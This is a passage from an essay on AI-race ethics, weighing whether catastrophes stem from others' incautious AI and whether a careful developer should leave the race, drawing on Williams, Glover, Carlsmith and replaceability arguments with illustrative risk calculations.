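| Countries fight over enforcement | An attack on a suspected AI project | No |
| Enforcement becomes oppressive | Police and surveillance | No |
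| A ban becomes permanent | The loss of what superintelligence could have provided | No |

### Routes that end with a dangerous launch

The clearest case of a catastrophe caused by someone else's incautious AI is one where a rival launches a system despite evidence that it is too dangerous. More caution by the rival would have prevented the disaster.

Even here, a catastrophe doesn't prove that the developer was undercautious. In the worked example with a background risk of 1% a year, the best time to launch was after one year, when the transition risk was still about 9%, so a developer could make the right decision and still cause a catastrophe. The danger can also increase without anyone being careless, if a highly skilled developer drops out and one that is worse at safety work launches at the best time it can manage.

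Overhang fits the claim if the people who end the pause allow everything at once when they could have let training runs grow gradually. It fits less well if a court strikes down the limit overnight. Each company might then hurry only because the others are, and none could slow the industry alone. Together they would be undercautious, but it would be hard to say which company should have acted differently.

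The false alarm also complicates the question because the same government is first too cautious and then not cautious enough. It imposes a needless three-year halt and later ignores a well-founded warning. Ignoring the warning is the immediate cause of the catastrophe, but that mistake isn't someone else's, and the government might have avoided it by being less cautious the first time.

### Routes that do not

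An authoritarian state with well-controlled AI is the hardest case to classify. A defender of the reduction claim could call the regime undercautious because a launch that subjects the world to a permanent dictatorship has terrible expected results, but this changes what the claim means. The usual remedy for undercaution is more testing and better alignment, which would make the AI obey the regime more reliably and so make lasting domination more likely. The fault lies in the rulers' aims, as it does when officials use a military AI to seize power at home.

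A pandemic or a nuclear war could strike during a long pause in AI development without any AI being involved. Bostrom makes a similar point about ordinary mortality. He answers the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies by saying one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Ordinary deaths don't amount to extinction, because new generations replace the dead, but they too happen without anyone launching a dangerous system. The claim that these catastrophes come down to someone else's incautious AI would gain a little support if a terrorist made the pathogen with the help of an AI model that a company should never have released, but none if the pathogen was natural or the attacker needed no AI.

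Enforcement is a subtler case, because the third step of the argument is true but the first is false. Universal caution would have prevented an oppressive enforcement regime, since nobody would need inspectors, surveillance or threats of attack if every developer could be trusted to hold back. But no one has launched a dangerous system. The regime responded to the possibility that someone might. Police forces similarly exist because some people commit crimes, but that doesn't make criminals responsible for everything the police do. A government that builds an oppressive apparatus to enforce a pause is responsible for doing so.

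For a war over enforcement, the answer similarly depends on the target. If the target really was a secret AI project, the incaution of those running it helped provoke the attack. If there was no such project, nobody had been incautious with AI, and the attackers acted on a mistaken fear of it. Permanent renunciation of AI can't be blamed on too little caution, and more caution by everyone would make it more likely.

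The claim that these catastrophes come down to someone else's incautious AI therefore defends unilateral restraint much better than it defends long collective restraint. In the earlier example, where a careful company leaves the race and the risk of extinction rises from 57.5% to 60%, all of the added risk comes from the rival's AI. A 30-year worldwide pause with a background risk of 0.1% a year carries a roughly 3% chance of catastrophe, none of it from incautious AI.

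### Causes that work through other people

Even if every route to catastrophe did end with somebody's reckless launch, excessive caution could still be a cause, because an event can have more than one. Suppose a night watchman overestimates the danger of an icy road and stays at home, and a burglar empties the warehouse. The burglar deserves the blame, but the watchman's absence made the burglary easier. The owner has no influence over burglars but may be able to prevent the next burglary by changing the rules about when watchmen stay at home.

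The company that leaves the race is in a similar position. Its departure added 2.5 percentage points to the risk. If the rival had stopped too, the risk would have been 10% instead of 60%, so the rival's decision to carry on added 50 points. By this measure, the rival's lack of caution matters 20 times as much as the company's excessive caution. The reduction claim is right about which error matters more in this example, but it would hold only if the company's departure had added no risk.

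Philosophers disagree about whether one person can be to blame for what another freely does. Blomberg quotes Marya Schechtman's statement that "a person can only be held responsible for her own actions", but notes that she immediately allows an exception for someone who somehow brought about the other person's action. A careful company that leaves the race may give its rival an opportunity or remove an obstacle, which is a weaker connection than making the rival launch something. That is a good reason to blame the company less, but it doesn't make catastrophe less likely. Overcaution is a mistake about expected results, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it.

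The reduction claim is harder to defend when several developers are reckless at once. If two companies would each have launched a similar system within the month, either can truthfully say that its own caution would have changed nothing. In *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, Petersson (2018) gives the example of an imaginary journal that rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection. Both do, so neither verdict alone makes a difference.

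One response, associated with Derek Parfit, is that the reviewers together harm the author even though neither does so alone. Petersson rejects this "plural harm principle". He thinks harming someone requires making a difference for the worse, and that accepting this has less radical consequences for wrongness and responsibility than people fear. On his view, two equally reckless companies may both launch without either one harming anyone, although either may still have acted wrongly. Neither company's undercaution made a difference by itself, so a defender of the reduction claim who wants to trace the catastrophe to undercaution must point to the two companies' combined behaviour.

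The same problem arises with failures to stop. If the world is safe only when both companies stop, and neither does, each can argue that stopping alone would have been useless. It would be strange if that excused both of them. Sartorio argues that people can be morally responsible for things they did not cause. If she is right, the two companies may share responsibility for an outcome that neither could have prevented alone.

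### Humanity's choice and one developer's

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is deciding. If humanity acted as a single agent, no rival could overtake it while it waited. It could end a pause gradually and would have no reason to let the reckless go first. For such an agent, every catastrophe in the table that ends with a misaligned launch is a case of too little caution. The remedy is more restraint by the incautious developers, and asking the careful ones to speed up would make no sense. Even this agent could make a catastrophic mistake through overcaution, either by waiting too long and suffering a pandemic or by renouncing superintelligence forever.

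A single company controls only its own speed, though it may have some influence over others. It can't choose to make every developer more careful, even if they all should be. If its restraint gives the lead to a worse developer, its decision has raised the probability of catastrophe, even though the rival could have prevented the problem.

A government can control some AI developers but not others. The US government can bind every American company, so it is partly responsible for a careless American laboratory, but it mostly has to plan around a careless Chinese one. If American law stopped only the most careful American company and one of the others caused a catastrophe, the cause would be too little caution by the government. If the law stopped all of them and a foreign developer launched a catastrophic AI instead, the government's restraint would have contributed, as critics fear. Whether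 a catastrophe counts as a result of too much caution or too little therefore depends partly on what the decision-maker could control.

A company may be able to change its rivals' behaviour by lobbying for regulation, offering a joint pause or publishing evidence that frightens them. The more influence it has, the less reasonable it is to treat their behaviour as given.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

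A developer might justify continuing to build AI by arguing that its own restraint could make things worse. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability that the technology his new employer is building will destroy humanity's future. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify any developer in taking that risk. He thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence rest on the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway.

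People use the same reasoning in many areas of life, and it often sounds like a bad excuse. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observes that most people are reluctant to take it very seriously in particular cases. But he finds the reasoning very hard to challenge, especially for anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly or entirely on their consequences.

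Bernard Williams made the best-known attack on it in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), using two examples. In the first, George, a chemist with small children, badly needs work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. In the second, Jim, a traveller, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to spare nineteen if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

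A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they produce, would say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams doubts that this is right for George, and he allows that it may be right for Jim, but not obviously so. He objects above all to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. The doctrine leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for his own actions. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, since Jim's refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot.

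Defenders of the reduction claim rely on a similar idea when they treat a rival's launch as the rival's doing. Williams supports them on responsibility, but he accepts that the twenty deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, and he doesn't think Jim could dismiss the matter as none of his business. Someone can agree with Williams and still conclude that dropping out of an AI race would raise the risk of extinction.

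George's position closely resembles that of a careful AI researcher who is offered a job at a leading company. George would fill a post that exists whether or not he takes it, and he would do the work more slowly than his replacement. The comparison is less flattering for the company itself, because a new AI company adds a competitor. Such a company is more like a chemist who founds a second weapons laboratory so that the first won't be the only one. The first laboratory carries on and may speed up. The reply that someone else would do it anyway applies to the work that would have happened without the newcomer, but not to any acceleration that the newcomer causes.

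### How far replaceability goes

Philosophers and careers advisers have worked out this reasoning in most detail for jobs. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) applies it to morally controversial careers that pay well enough to support large donations. He considers the objections that such work does harm and that it compromises a person's integrity. But he thinks every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration, so what would otherwise have happened should matter to non-utilitarians too.

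80,000 Hours helped to popularise the argument and then partly retreated from it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) keeps the basic point that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has a true impact of less than 100 lives if another surgeon would have taken the job. But 80,000 Hours lists "ignoring direct harm" among the ways people misuse the argument, and asks anyone who claims to have little impact for a much more detailed analysis.

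Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, explains one reason why the analysis is difficult. A simple comparison considers only the person who takes the job and the next candidate, but that candidate would have left another job open, somebody else would have filled that one, and so on. If a safety researcher declines a post at one AI company, the replacement might come from a university, a rival AI company or outside the field, with quite different effects.

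When a company leaves the field, its researchers may join competitors, who will also gain its customers and may get the chips it would have bought. This could make an unopposed rival faster than it was before. But some of the researchers might move to government or independent safety work. Carlsmith feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this thought experiment has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

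Replaceability also influences how people assign responsibility. In Wu and Gerstenberg's model (*If not me, then who?*, 2024), people imagine someone else in a person's place and consider how likely the outcome was to change. The model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. It describes how people judge responsibility, not necessarily how they should. If it applies to AI companies, each company in a more crowded race could feel less responsible, even though the extra competition made the race more dangerous.

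### Refusing to be the one who does it

One reason Carlsmith gives for dropping out of the race is that a developer may decide it is unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it anyway. This reason doesn't depend on making the world safer, unlike others he lists, such as reducing the pressure on everyone else to race.

Glover discusses this kind of refusal under the heading "The Solzhenitsyn principle", according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). An obvious objection is that refusing is self-indulgent, because the developer avoids doing wrong itself while everyone else faces more danger. Williams thinks this objection proves less than it seems to. A person who refuses to do something terrible is avoiding an unpleasant feeling, but that feeling expresses a belief that the act would be wrong, and calling it squeamish doesn't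 show that the belief is mistaken. But he also remarks that the villagers, quite properly, have no interest in Jim's integrity. Likewise, the billions of people whose lives depend on an AI race have no interest in a developer's integrity.

A rough calculation shows how much a developer would have to care about its own role for this reason to be decisive. In the familiar example, the careful company has even odds of winning and a 50% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If it stays, there is a 25% chance that its own AI kills everyone and a 32.5% chance that the rival's does. If it leaves, those chances become zero and 60%. Leaving is better for anyone who thinks destroying humanity is more than 1.1 times as bad as failing to stop a rival from destroying it. The table repeats the calculation for other invented risks, always with even odds of winning.

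| Company's own risk | Rival's risk in a race | Rival's risk alone | Total risk if the company stays | How much worse one's own catastrophe must be to justify leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 60% | 57.5% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 12.5% | 4 times |
| 5% | 90% | 90% | 47.5% | 18 times |

A very dangerous developer needs only a slight preference for not causing the catastrophe itself to justify leaving, but a developer far safer than its rival needs a very strong one. Some people would reject this calculation because they think killing everyone is forbidden, whatever a rival does. But an absolute rule is hard to apply to risks, since it would seem to forbid a launch with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster.

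An AI developer's position is harder to defend than Jim's for two reasons. Jim knows that he would kill one person and save nineteen, whereas the developer would risk everyone's lives in the hope of preventing a somewhat worse risk. The villagers are also begging Jim to act, while most of the people the developer would put at risk have not asked for it.

Holden Karnofsky combines the two kinds of reason in an interview that a reader quotes below Carlsmith's essay. Speaking for himself, he says that if he ran a company whose AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and do safety research, because "I don't want to be a part of this." If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. Announcing one might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh at it and continue the race. He thinks deciding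 which is more likely takes a difficult political judgement.

### An excuse that every racer can use

Every company in the race can reply that someone else will do it anyway. If they all use this excuse, each is the "someone else" the others mean, and they may all build something that none would have built alone.

Each company can be right that quitting the race by itself would raise the risk of catastrophe, even if all of them quitting together would lower it. Suppose five developers have equal chances of winning. Four are reluctant to race, and if one of them wins a race, the risk of catastrophe is 65%. The fifth will continue whatever the others do, and the risk if it wins is 75% in a race and 60% if it is the only developer left. With all five racing, the overall risk is 67%. If one reluctant developer quits and the pressure on the others stays the same, the risk rises to 67.5%. If all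 four quit, it falls to 60%.

Carlsmith rejects one argument for Anthropic shutting down by itself, which is that each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. Some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead regardless. A careful company's decision is not linked to theirs in the way the argument requires, so it can't assume they would follow the same policy.

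His reply is a good objection to any plan that depends on everyone stopping voluntarily. It is weaker in the example, where four developers do better by leaving together even though the fifth never stops. One determined racer therefore doesn't fully excuse the reluctant companies. Before relying on that excuse, they would have to find out how many of their competitors are equally reluctant and whether those competitors would accept a joint commitment. Carlsmith's position is compatible with this, because he wants Anthropic to support the right kind of collective restraint and thinks a time may come when it should drop out alone.

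Williams argues that setting a bad example can matter to a utilitarian only if other people misjudge their own situation, because if their situation were really the same, copying the best action would be best for them too. That holds for one agent at a time, but the four reluctant developers are in identical situations, and together they produce a worse result even though each makes the best choice available to it. Ordinary confusion is also likely, since a careless company can copy a careful one's justification without being any safer than the competitor it claims to be holding off.

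Refusal can set an example too. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If one company's departure made it easier for staff elsewhere to object, a simple comparison with the next company in line would miss that effect. In the two-company example, a 5% chance that the rival would follow was enough to cancel the added risk from leaving, but nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower.

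The people best placed to judge the excuse usually have a financial interest in accepting it. Carlsmith acknowledges that employees with shares in an AI company, especially its leaders, could lose a lot of money if it dropped out of the race. He planned to accept shares himself, at least at first, and to keep reconsidering. Another Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions, but admitted that outsiders had no reason to believe him. A company could make its excuse more credible by stating in advance what evidence would make it stop, and letting people who own none of its shares decide whether that evidence exists.
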